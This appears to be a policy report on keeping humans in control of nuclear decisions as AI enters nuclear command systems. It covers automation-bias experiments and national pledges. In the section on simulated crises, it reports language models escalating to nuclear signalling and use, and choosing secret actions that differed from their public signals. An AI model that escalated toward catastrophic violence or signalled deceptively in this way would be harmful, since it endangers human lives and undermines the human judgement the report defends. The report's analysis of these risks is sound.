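# Keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions: treaties, national declarations, transparency and voluntary codes

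## What is human control of a nuclear decision, and where does AI enter?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends orders to its forces. Nine states have nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five of them as nuclear weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other four, India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, are outside the treaty. *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) reports that all five recognised states are considering artificial intelligence (AI) for functions that bear on nuclear decisions. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) records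 that by October 2025 China, France, the United Kingdom, the United States and Pakistan had endorsed some statement that humans should keep control of nuclear use. Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had no clear official position on AI in nuclear forces.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems vary considerably between states. The United States and Russia each run a large, complex system, built mostly during the Cold War, under a single decision-maker. China's system is simpler and newer, while India and Pakistan give authority to councils headed by their prime ministers. The American system is the best documented among the nine nuclear-armed states, although much of it remains secret.

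### One decision, from warning to execution

The decision chain is the sequence from warning through assessment, options and authorisation to the execution of a nuclear order. In the United States it spans about 250 separate systems, according to an estimate cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes two competing demands on these systems as an "always/never" requirement. The forces must always be able to carry out a president's order, and no weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without such an order.

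Within minutes after a missile leaves its silo, infrared satellites detect the heat of its engines. Ground radars in places such as Alaska and Greenland then track it in mid-course. Computers compare the signals with preset thresholds and raise an alert automatically. In the American system, an alert requires detection by at least two independent sensor systems, as Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) explain in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*. The two systems work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, so a single fault is less likely to produce both signals. AI could speed up the search for patterns in the sensor data and detect launch preparations in satellite images before any missile flies.

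The next step is to assess whether the alert is real and what is coming. Software already merges the sensor feeds and calculates each missile's trajectory, likely point of impact and time to target, while analysts compare the result with other intelligence. According to a news report carried by Ideastream Public Media (2017), the early-warning team in Colorado had three minutes to tell a real missile from a false alarm. AI could combine more kinds of data in that time and separate warheads from decoys, but it could also add errors. Saltini notes that image-recognition models sometimes detect objects that are not there, and Su and colleagues point out that there have been very few nuclear crises on which to train a model.

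If the attack still looks real, the president joins an emergency conference with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military leaders. They present the assessment and explain the options, according to the Congressional Research Service. Software at US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for nuclear forces, already displays options with their consequences, and decision-support tools let commanders run "what-if" simulations. AI could go further and recommend a course of action. It could also continuously re-rank targets as intelligence arrives, which Saltini and colleagues call adaptive targeting.

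According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), only the president can order nuclear use in the United States, and advisers may counsel but must then transmit and implement the order. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces this rule to a National Security Council decision of 1948. In India, only the political council of the Nuclear Command Authority can authorise use. In every arrangement Lin knows of (*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*), national leaders make the decision and a human chain of command passes it down, so no leader has a button that launches a missile directly.

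The execution step again relies heavily on machines. Once a person has decided, software composes an authenticated order, which travels by landline, satellite and very-low-frequency transmitters that reach submerged submarines, with relay aircraft as a backup if the ground stations are destroyed. AI could help find a working route through a network that an enemy is jamming or bombing.

Automation and AI have been part of nuclear operations for decades, as the Institute for Security and Technology notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025). The older programs follow rules that engineers wrote, and they behave predictably in situations those rules cover. Deep-learning models, including the large language models behind chatbots, derive correlations from training data, and nobody can fully trace how a large one gets from input to output.

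Analysts disagree about how far deep learning has already entered NC3. In July 2025 Saltini and colleagues judged it highly likely that integration was under way. Two months later Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general who takes the risks seriously, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state even intended to put AI directly into NC3. Saltini and colleagues rely partly on agreements between AI companies and American nuclear weapons laboratories, which are weak evidence because the laboratories do research and do not run warning centres. They also cite General Anthony Cotton, then the commander of STRATCOM, who called AI central to the modernisation of NC3. His statement is harder to reconcile with Shanahan's claim, although he was describing a plan rather than existing use. Lin observes that the public does not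 know how any particular country uses AI for any particular purpose in nuclear command.

### Launching, advising and supplying data

AI could play three roles in a nuclear decision. It could launch weapons without human involvement. It could advise the person who decides, by assessing an attack or recommending a response. Or it could supply data to the systems that advise that person, possibly from well outside the nuclear forces. For example, an image-recognition program that sorts surveillance footage for a conventional command may contribute one line to an intelligence summary that may reach the president.

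Almost no one defends launching nuclear weapons without a human decision. Lin finds no serious proposal for it, and Shanahan considers the danger well understood and relatively easy to prohibit. Leaders' self-interest is surely part of the reason, because nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems exist to preserve their authority through an attack, and automating the launch order would give that authority away.

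Using AI for advice, by contrast, has real attractions. Cotton has argued that AI can give commanders a single picture of events far faster than traditional methods, and this might leave more time to think. The objection, which can hold even if Cotton is right, is that a recommendation may reach the president when nobody has time to ask what it is based on, from a model whose workings nobody could explain anyway.

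The data that feeds nuclear systems makes it hard to decide where limits on AI should apply. Shanahan worries that leaders may not know that AI has shaped their understanding of a crisis. Many American NC3 systems also serve conventional missions, an overlap that specialists call entanglement. A rule against AI in "nuclear" systems would therefore either leave out much of the data that reaches them or extend into ordinary military intelligence, where armed forces want AI for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons. Some uses are uncontroversial. Lin mentions auto-complete in the word processors that nuclear staffs use to write reports, and sees promise in software that predicts when a missile part will fail. Most of the uses that governments might seriously adopt, and so have reason to argue about, fall between these and the launch order.

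### In the loop and in control

Having a human in the loop means that a step cannot happen unless a person acts to approve it. Effective human control also requires that the person have the information, time and authority to reject a machine's proposal.

Lin describes a system that has a human in the loop but no effective human control. Software processes satellite and radar data, classifies the data as showing an attack under way, and sends a high-confidence recommendation to the national leader, with no other person involved at any point. The leader must approve any action, but knows only what the software has supplied and so has no independent grounds for refusing. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should raise doubts, makes refusal even less likely.

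A false alarm in November 1979 illustrates what an independent ground might be. A training tape had ended up in an operational American warning computer, and a realistic tape reproduces the sensor data of a real attack. Lin argues that an AI integrating all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified the event as genuine. Recognising the mistake required someone who could consider information beyond the sensor data.

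Lin also points out that the extent of "the loop" is uncertain. It plainly includes the decision to launch, but whether it includes assessing early warning or drafting recommendations is debatable. Su and colleagues found that governments had not fully specified which actions must remain under human control. The closest thing to a specification comes from United Nations talks on autonomous conventional weapons. A 2024 UN report on those talks lists what states think a human operator needs: enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, and the ability to exercise judgement, to limit targets, duration and area, to change the mission, and to interrupt the system or switch it off. Most of these requirements also apply to nuclear warning and planning. The last does not apply to a ballistic missile in flight, which nobody can recall, so humans have to exercise control before launch.

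Effective human control is a matter of degree, and it was already limited before machine learning. Three minutes is very little time to judge an alarm, whatever software is used.

### Why there is so little time

An intercontinental ballistic missile can reach the continental United States in under thirty minutes. A state that fears losing missiles in fixed silos to a first strike may adopt a launch-on-warning posture, which allows it to fire after sensors report an attack but before warheads land. The entire decision chain must then fit within the missile's flight time. If the sensors are wrong, a state that launches on warning starts a nuclear war by mistake. Brookings (2020) describes an American launch process that can take only minutes, even under attack. Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary, and Sam Nunn, a former senator, have objected through NTI, a nuclear security organisation,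 that the procedures favour speed over consultation and deliberation.

The United States keeps this option, although its officials tend to call it "launch under attack". Su and colleagues report that outside analysts describe Russia's posture in similar terms, that Washington believes China may be moving towards such a posture, and that some observers see India building the means for it. Neighbouring countries can have much less time to decide. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that during the conflict of May 2025 Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead.

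Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, removes much of the pressure to launch quickly. A leader who trusts that missile submarines at sea will survive can wait to see whether an apparent attack is real. AI may weaken that trust even if it is never used in NC3. An adversary that combined AI with better sensors might learn to find submarines or mobile missile launchers. A state that feared this could adopt launch on warning, or automate more of its own decision chain, to keep its deterrent credible. A May 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory, cited advances of this kind in arguing for road-mobile missiles to supplement submarines.

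Faster machines could detect an attack earlier and so lengthen the president's share of the thirty minutes. Saltini warns of the opposite effect, in which the system moves so fast that its operators become observers. Much depends on whether a government uses the minutes it saves to deliberate or to tighten its launch schedule. In some crises, as Shanahan notes, leaders would have days or weeks, and the greater danger may then be that their picture of the enemy has gradually become inaccurate.

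### Four instruments and two questions

A government that wants to strengthen a promise of human control, whether its own or a rival's, has four instruments. A binding treaty with verification would legally require its parties to keep specified steps of the decision chain under human control, and would set rules for how they gather and judge evidence of each other's compliance. No such treaty exists, and in May 2026 Cortino and Murphy found no legal framework that binds nuclear-armed states to keep a human in the loop. Declaratory policy is what a state says publicly about when and how it would use nuclear weapons, and who would decide. A government can adopt or drop it without negotiating with anyone.

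Mutual transparency means that rivals share information about their systems and procedures. It relies on confidence-building measures, voluntary steps such as notifications or hotlines that are meant to reduce suspicion and misunderstanding. A non-binding code is a set of principles that states endorse together without accepting a legal duty. One example is the Blueprint for Action from the 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which includes a point on human control in nuclear decisions.

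In judging any of these commitments, it helps to ask who would gain by breaking it and who could tell. A state is tempted to defect, which means breaking a commitment openly or in secret while others keep it, only where automation offers an advantage it would otherwise forgo. Satellites can count silos and submarines, but they cannot show what code is running inside a command post. The answers can differ along the decision chain. A state with secure submarines has little use for an automatic launch order, yet it may want faster assessment as much as any of its rivals, and outsiders would find it very hard to detect a change in assessment software.

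## Can a person be in the loop and still not be in control?

All four instruments involve much the same promise from a state, that it will not use a nuclear weapon unless a person approves. The promise reduces risk only if that person will sometimes refuse when the machine is wrong. An officer refused in one famous case, but trained crews in other cases did not.

### Petrov's alarm, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. A siren went off, and the main display showed a missile launch from a base in the United States. Over the next few minutes the computer registered four more launches and rated the warning's reliability at the highest level. Relations with Washington were very bad because a Soviet fighter had shot down a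 Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Petrov had no power to launch anything, but he had to judge the alarm and report it to his superiors, who would have had even less time than he did.

He reported the alarm as false. In interviews years later he gave several reasons. He had been trained to expect an American first strike to involve many missiles at once, and five made no sense as the opening of a war. As an engineer, he knew the satellite system had been rushed into service, and he did not fully trust it. Officers watching the satellites' optical picture could not make out a rocket plume, although viewing conditions were poor. Ground radars showed nothing either, but at first this proved little, since a real missile would still have been below their horizon. He put the odds of a real attack at about even, then had to wait until the radars would have picked up incoming warheads, and they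 detected none.

The cause was sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an angle that lined up with the satellites' view of the American missile fields. The software classified the glare as missile exhaust.

Petrov's former commander confirmed in the 1990s that the alarm had happened, but only Petrov could say what he had been thinking. His superiors might have waited for radar confirmation whatever he told them, so nobody knows whether a different report would have led to a launch. He also relied on a guess about American planning when he reasoned from the number of missiles, and he would have been wrong if the attack had been a small strike on the Soviet leadership. Even so, the account helps explain how an operator can doubt a warning. Petrov had an expectation that did not come from the satellites, other instruments to consult, some knowledge of the machine's faults and a few minutes to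 think.

### The Patriot crews, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew. The Patriot's computer had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars such as the battery's own. The operators checked for the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft and received none, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about one minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

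Britain's Ministry of Defence published its findings in 2004. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were so broad that an ordinary aircraft descending to land could meet them. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew had a poorer picture of the surrounding airspace than they should have had. Their training had focused on recognising threats in general and had done little to prepare them for false alarms. If they had waited a little longer to fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

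Less than two weeks later, another Patriot battery destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the system's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust its software. The army had a reason for this, since a crew facing a salvo of real missiles has no time to question each track. But the training also taught the people in the loop to do the opposite of Petrov, who doubted his system's warning.

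People can also wrongly reject a machine's correct output. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output and relied on their own mistaken judgement. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for the general tendency to reject sound automated advice. The *Vincennes* case complicates any rule that simply gives the human the last word.

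### What experiments show

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tried to measure how often people defer to a machine, which incidents cannot show. Their survey experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), covered 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom, China and Russia (urban adults only in the last two). Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail to judge whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with a limit of seven or ten seconds. They gave a first answer each time, and in most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their mind. The recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The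 researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right.

People with almost no background in AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among the most experienced. An introductory course could therefore leave an officer on a nuclear staff with just enough knowledge to be most prone to automation bias.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets' results in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye, with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%, but these percentages are lowered by including trials in which the advice was right. Looking only at wrong advice,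 and adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%.

The two groups rejected correct advice at nearly the same rate, 44.4% for the cadets and 45.1% for the public. The researchers read this as widespread algorithm aversion, but the figure is probably inflated because they counted anyone who did not switch answers as rejecting the advice. The figure is based on about as many trials as there were easy rounds with AI advice, which suggests that it includes people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to switch. The researchers accept that the measure cannot separate participants' distrust of the machine from confidence in their own judgment.

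The result for automation bias is more solid, and it is encouraging because it suggests that training helps. But it does not settle the question for nuclear decisions. The cadets took the test in 2025 and the public in 2022, the task took seconds with nothing at stake, and nobody has run a comparable experiment on the people who advise presidents. The experiment also did not test for errors of omission, in which an operator fails to act because the machine raised no alert.

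Another finding in the same paper bears on what a machine should display. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested, while the description made little difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of good calibration. But the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the cadets were responding to a label. This is sensible when labels are honest, but it would make a misleading label more dangerous with trained officers than with untrained ones.

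Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Operators of a warning system that worked faultlessly for twenty years would learn to stop checking it.

### How much a human check is worth

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that pledges of human control may offer "little more than an illusion of safety". They propose that states set a numerical limit on the risk of accidental launch, such as one in ten million per year, and show that their systems stay below it. The idea comes from civil nuclear power. In 1986 the American regulator set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation and left designers some freedom in how to meet it.

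The method is an event tree, which traces how an initial fault could pass each safeguard in turn. Suppose an AI generates threat data that does not correspond to any real object. Redundant systems may correct it, and if they fail, human operators may catch it by checking the original sensor readings. For this one kind of fault the calculation is:

annual risk = (false reports per year) × (chance that the redundant systems miss one) × (chance that the people also miss it, given that the systems have).

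Automation bias affects the last term. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is one false report a year, that redundant systems miss one in 10,000, and that people miss one in 1,000. The yearly risk is then one in ten million, which is Saltini and Pan's example limit. But people see only the reports that have passed every automatic check, which are the ones they have most reason to believe. If they accept one in ten of the false reports that reach them, the risk rises to one in 100,000, a hundred times the limit. The West Point cadets accepted wrong advice about one time in twelve on a task they could check by eye. Their rate does not transfer to a warning centre, but it suggests that one in 1,000 is optimistic.

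This technique is harder to apply to nuclear command than to reactors, because reactor engineers have long operating records to draw on and nobody has a comparable record of AI failures in nuclear crises. Saltini and Pan concede that the technique is weak on human and organisational factors, and that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. They think trying would still be worthwhile, because it would show how little a bare promise of human control guarantees. That seems right, although a government could also use a spurious number to justify a system it already wanted.

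### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also asked what a language model would recommend, or do, in a nuclear crisis. In the best-known study, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, issued a public signal and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

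Press accounts of the study repeat a figure of 95%, which refers to two different results in Payne's paper. The first concerns nuclear signalling, such as announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. At least one side signalled in every game, and both sides did in 95% of games. The second is a separate count, which found that 95% of games reached the level Payne labels tactical use. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses the first result in its headline, and Payne gives the second further down. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* uses the second and reports detonations in 20 of the 21 matches.

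The second figure may overstate how often models used nuclear weapons. Payne gave each option a hidden score and counted any action at 450 or above as tactical use. A limited nuclear strike scores 450, but two higher-scoring options, at 850 and 950, are threats to destroy cities, so a model that jumped straight to one of these threats would count as having used a weapon. Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose extreme but lower-scoring actions, at 725 and 950, and a rule that simulates accidents by randomly raising an action one to three steps turned them into full-scale war.

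The design of the game also rewarded escalation. In each turn, the side with the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won outright. In one scenario, the models were told that the side that struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Given these conditions, it is not very surprising that no model ever chose any of the eight options involving a concession. The study had not been peer reviewed, according to Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*, and Payne says that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding.

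A different method gives much lower numbers. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, for a single recommendation in each of 76 crisis scenarios written by specialists, with no opponent and no score. Depending on the model, between 8% and 23% of answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use. No model recommended actual use in more than 1.9% of its answers. These figures are lower than Payne's partly because they are shares of single answers, while his are shares of whole games in which either side could cross the nuclear threshold on any turn. The gap also suggests that a model's aggressiveness depends heavily on the situation it is placed in.

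Neither study tests a model advising a human leader who could question its answers. Payne's models commanded forces and played against other models. Jensen and colleagues had theirs choose from a fixed list, a format they say does not represent how anyone should use such systems. No experiment has yet shown what a president would do with a model's advice. Both studies also used general-purpose products, whereas a military might train its own models on different material.

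The instability of the models' answers carries over better to a real crisis. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline, though the deadline games also had different storylines, which may explain part of the difference. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Some of this disagreement arose because they ran the models at a setting that permits random variation. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That may reflect a reasonable view of North Korea's position or a prejudice absorbed from the training text, and the benchmark can't be used to tell which. A leader who asks once in a crisis sees one answer, with no sign that asking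 again, or wording the question slightly differently, might have produced another.

### The case that AI would make things safer

None of this shows that a warning centre is safer without AI. The Soviet software that raised the false alarm in 1983 used no machine learning, and the *Vincennes* crew made the error themselves. Lin argues that AI could speed up the work of resolving conflicting signals, such as those Petrov faced when his satellites and other instruments disagreed. A model trained to recognise sunlight reflected off high cloud might have identified the five reported launches as false within seconds. Lin also sees uses for AI in controlling access to nuclear weapons, and in preparing plans before a conflict, when staff have time to check the work.

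The argument is strongest for errors that leave a trace in the sensor data. Instruments can record the differences between glare and rocket exhaust, so better software could learn to tell them apart, given enough examples. In the training-tape alarm of 1979, however, the evidence of the mistake lay outside the data. A state that studied only the first kind of error before adopting AI warning systems would have reason to feel safer but would still be exposed to the second kind.

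Lin lists features that make an AI application less risky: low stakes, commercial development of the same technique, time for human review, clear criteria for judging performance, and the ability to isolate the system and limit the damage if it fails. Predictive maintenance has most of these features, but attack assessment has very few, because the stakes are the highest there are, time is short, and there has never been a real nuclear missile attack to test the software against.

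It is also uncertain what a government would do with the time it saved. Kahn and colleagues report that in the American war against Iran in 2026, an AI-enabled targeting system gave senior commanders information within minutes that had previously taken hours or days. The forces used the speed to strike thousands of targets in a short period. That was a conventional campaign in which speed was the aim, and a nuclear command might behave differently. Still, it is the best recent evidence on the point, and it does not suggest that a government would automatically use the extra time to deliberate.

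A state could keep much of the benefit of AI by letting software look for reasons to doubt an alarm but not raise one. A launch would then need a human decision and could not go ahead while any doubt the software had flagged was unresolved. On Kahn and colleagues' account of the *Vincennes*, such a rule would have stopped the crew from firing. The risk is that the software may wrongly dismiss a real attack. A country with secure submarines can tolerate that mistake, but one that relies on launch on warning may feel that it cannot. Lin argues that removing vulnerable silo-based missiles would reduce the danger from false alarms, whatever software a state uses.

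### What a commitment would have to protect

For human approval to work as a safeguard, a commitment has to cover the conditions under which the person approves. The cases and experiments point to five such conditions, which apply whether the commitment is a treaty, a declaration or a code.

The first is provenance, meaning that the decision-maker should know where each piece of information came from, including which parts a model produced and from what data. Otherwise a leader cannot tell that three alarming reports all derive from one satellite feed. It would also have helped in 1979 to know what had put the data into the computer.

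A system should state accurately how confident it is. Petrov's computer gave its false warning the highest reliability rating, and the West Point cadets gave weight to a description unrelated to the quality of the advice. For a language model, an easy check is to ask the same question several times in different words and show the leader how much the answers differ. Differing answers are a clear warning, but a model can also repeat the same mistake, so consistent answers may still be wrong.

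The person also needs evidence that has not passed through the same software. The Patriot crew lacked such evidence while their communications equipment was still in transit, and Lin's fully automated chain would remove it altogether. Infrared satellites and ground radars are independent sources only if different systems, and preferably different people, interpret their data. If one model merges both feeds and issues a single assessment, an error in that model affects how both are interpreted.

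How long a person has to decide depends more on nuclear posture than on computing. The Patriot crew had a minute, and waiting a little longer would probably have corrected the error. If a commitment keeps a human in the loop but leaves launch on warning in place, that person has only minutes to decide. The commitment could instead set a minimum period for deliberation, though a state that fears losing its silos in an attack would resist one.

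Freedom to refuse is the hardest of the five to write down. It requires that no weapon launches by default if the person hesitates, and that procedures do not direct staff to accept the machine's classification. It also depends on what happens to an officer who rejects an alarm. Petrov received no reward for his decision, and his superiors reprimanded him for failing to fill in the operations log that night.

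## What have nuclear-armed states promised, and what holds them to it?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues counted five in October 2025. India has since made its own statement, and Russia included one in its national report to the 2026 NPT review conference, which the treaty's members hold about every five years. Several of these promises cover only the moment of authorisation, while the American, British and French one covers much more of the decision chain, at least on paper. All of them are statements that a government could change on its own, except for one clause in an American statute.

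### The national pledges

The idea entered American policy through the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress. In 2021 the commission recommended that leading states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Chris McGuire, who had worked for the commission, then proposed a similar statement at the White House. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former American officials, he recalls that people at the Department of Defense found the idea weird. He says the statement got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out an administration's nuclear policy, almost because people at the department "had bigger fish to fry". If he remembers correctly, the pledge met little resistance because it didn't rule out anything the Pentagon wanted to do.

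The other official in the interview, Pranay Vaddi, ran arms control policy on President Biden's National Security Council. He says the United States was the first of the five recognised nuclear weapon states to make such a commitment, and that Britain and France followed later that year. But Britain published its pledge first, in June 2022. The three allies submitted a joint working paper to the NPT review conference in August, and the US posture review came out in October. The Pentagon had given Congress a classified version in March, which may explain Vaddi's recollection.

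The table lists the main statements. The wording comes from the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, except for India's October statement, which News India Times reported. Governments have not fully specified which steps they mean, so the fourth column is based on the plain meaning of their statements.

| State | Date and place | Wording | Steps of the decision chain covered | Legal status |
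|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | June 2022, defence AI strategy | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Authorisation; others unclear | National policy |
| France, United Kingdom, United States | August 2022, NPT working paper | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on use | Warning to execution, where "critical" | Joint political commitment |
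| United States | October 2022, Nuclear Posture Review | A human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" presidential decisions on use | Warning to execution, where "critical" | Executive policy |
| United States | December 2024, section 1638 of the defence authorisation act | "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Execution | Statute, as a statement of policy |
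| United States | May 2026, report for the NPT conference | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Warning to execution | Executive policy |
| China | November 2024, with the United States | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Authorisation | Political statement |
| China | November 2025, arms control white paper | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Execution; others unclear | National policy |
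| Russia | 2026, report for the NPT conference | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (machine translation) | Unspecified | Description of practice |
| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution of December 2024 | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Authorisation | Support for a principle |
| India | February 2026, Conference on Disarmament | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Authorisation; perhaps others | National policy |
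| India | 19 October 2026, UN disarmament committee | "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" | Authorisation | Support for a principle |

Russia's statement is the hardest to hold it to, because it describes what Russia already does and contains no promise about the future. A "decisive role" for human judgment could mean a general who weighs every warning, or a president who approves whatever the warning system recommends. In an earlier comment on the UN resolution of December 2024, Russia called human control over weapons that use AI "an important constraint", but opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control", "traceability" and "explainability" into international agreements because, it said, international law does not clearly define them. The objection has some merit, because the terms are vague. But a leader who wants to know where a warning came from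 wants something very close to traceability, and Russia proposed no better word for it. Pakistan endorses "meaningful human control", so even the states that have made pledges do not use the same terms.

China's white paper covers "all relevant weapons systems" and also calls for human beings to "take the ultimate responsibility". A government could satisfy the second requirement by punishing an officer after the event. India's position became vaguer between February and October 2026. In February its foreign secretary said what would happen with India's own weapons, and used the phrase "decisions regarding nuclear weapons", which could include raising the alert level or moving warheads closer to their missiles. In October an Indian member of parliament, Manish Tewari, told the UN committee what states in general should do, and mentioned only the decision to use the weapons. Nothing suggests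 that India meant to retreat, and Tewari acknowledged in the same speech that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions". But the change shows how easily a pledge can shift when there is no agreed text.

The Arms Control Association lists no pledge from Israel or North Korea. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and a promise about who would decide to use them would come close to confirming it. Outsiders can therefore infer little about Israeli practice from the absence of a pledge.

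North Korea's law on nuclear forces, adopted in September 2022, is closer to the opposite. It gives Kim Jong Un sole command, but it also provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command system. The law does not specify whether a machine would start that strike or officers would carry out orders given in advance. Standing orders seem likelier, because North Korea has few early-warning sensors that could trigger a machine. In either case, Kim would not be making the decision at the time.

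### "Informing and executing" or "the decision to use"

The pledges differ mainly in a few words. "The decision to use nuclear weapons" is the authorisation step. "Informing" that decision covers everything before it, from the satellite that detects a missile to the list of options on the president's screen, and "executing" it covers writing and sending the order.

In Lin's fully automated chain, the leader who gives approval is the only person involved. The chain is compatible with human control over "the decision to use", but it would break the allies' 2022 commitment because no human takes part in informing the leader.

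The wordings also differ in what they allow after approval. Vaddi imagines a president who approves an option as a whole, after which autonomous weapons already in the region find and strike their targets without further approval. He raises this as a question for perhaps thirty years from now, and says no American nuclear delivery system has such autonomy today. The president's approval would be enough under the narrower wording, but whether it was enough under the broader wording would depend on whether choosing a target is an action "critical" to executing the decision.

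The word "critical" is vague. American computers already raise missile alerts automatically and merge data from different sensors, and the US government evidently does not regard this as a breach. Having a human in the loop for warning must therefore mean something weaker than having a human do the work, perhaps that an analyst reviews the result before it is passed on. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of "in the loop" does not clarify this, because it concerns weapons that need a human operator to select and authorise specific targets, and nobody in a warning centre is selecting targets.

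McGuire reads the pledge he proposed more narrowly than its text. He calls "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong and expects AI to be used throughout the system, with large benefits for early warning. This is consistent with the pledge as long as people check the results. But he also thinks that once nuclear weapons start flying "all bets are off", and that AI might then make many decisions, possibly including decisions to use more weapons. The pledge in the posture review applies "in all cases" and covers ending nuclear use as well as starting it, so read literally, it would rule this out. A Chinese or Russian official who read both the pledge and McGuire's interview could reasonably wonder which describes American plans.

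The Trump administration's report of May 2026 kept the pledge but dropped the phrase "all actions critical to". The Arms Control Association treats the new version as a reaffirmation, as its drafters probably intended. Read strictly, though, the old wording required a person at every critical action, while a single person somewhere in the process might satisfy the new wording. If the pledge were a treaty, the other parties could have demanded an explanation of the change.

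Even the broadest wording requires only that a person be present. None of the statements in the table guarantees that person independent evidence, a minimum time to decide or protection for refusing. A state could fully comply with the 2022 commitment even if its warning crew had learned to accept the computer's output, as the Patriot crews had in 2003.

### Biden and Xi, November 2024

On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and, in the words both governments published, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Vaddi says the United States worked for a couple of years to get China to agree to this. The statement is much simpler and narrower than the American pledge. It covers only authorisation, presumably because China would accept nothing broader.

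Vaddi says of the statement, "I wouldn't call it an agreement", but he counts it as a success that both governments included the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting. China rarely says anything about nuclear policy, as McGuire notes, but in this case its president did. Because the two texts match, neither government can easily claim later that the other misunderstood it. But neither committed to doing anything more, such as explaining what human control means in its own forces.

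### Trump and Xi, November 2026

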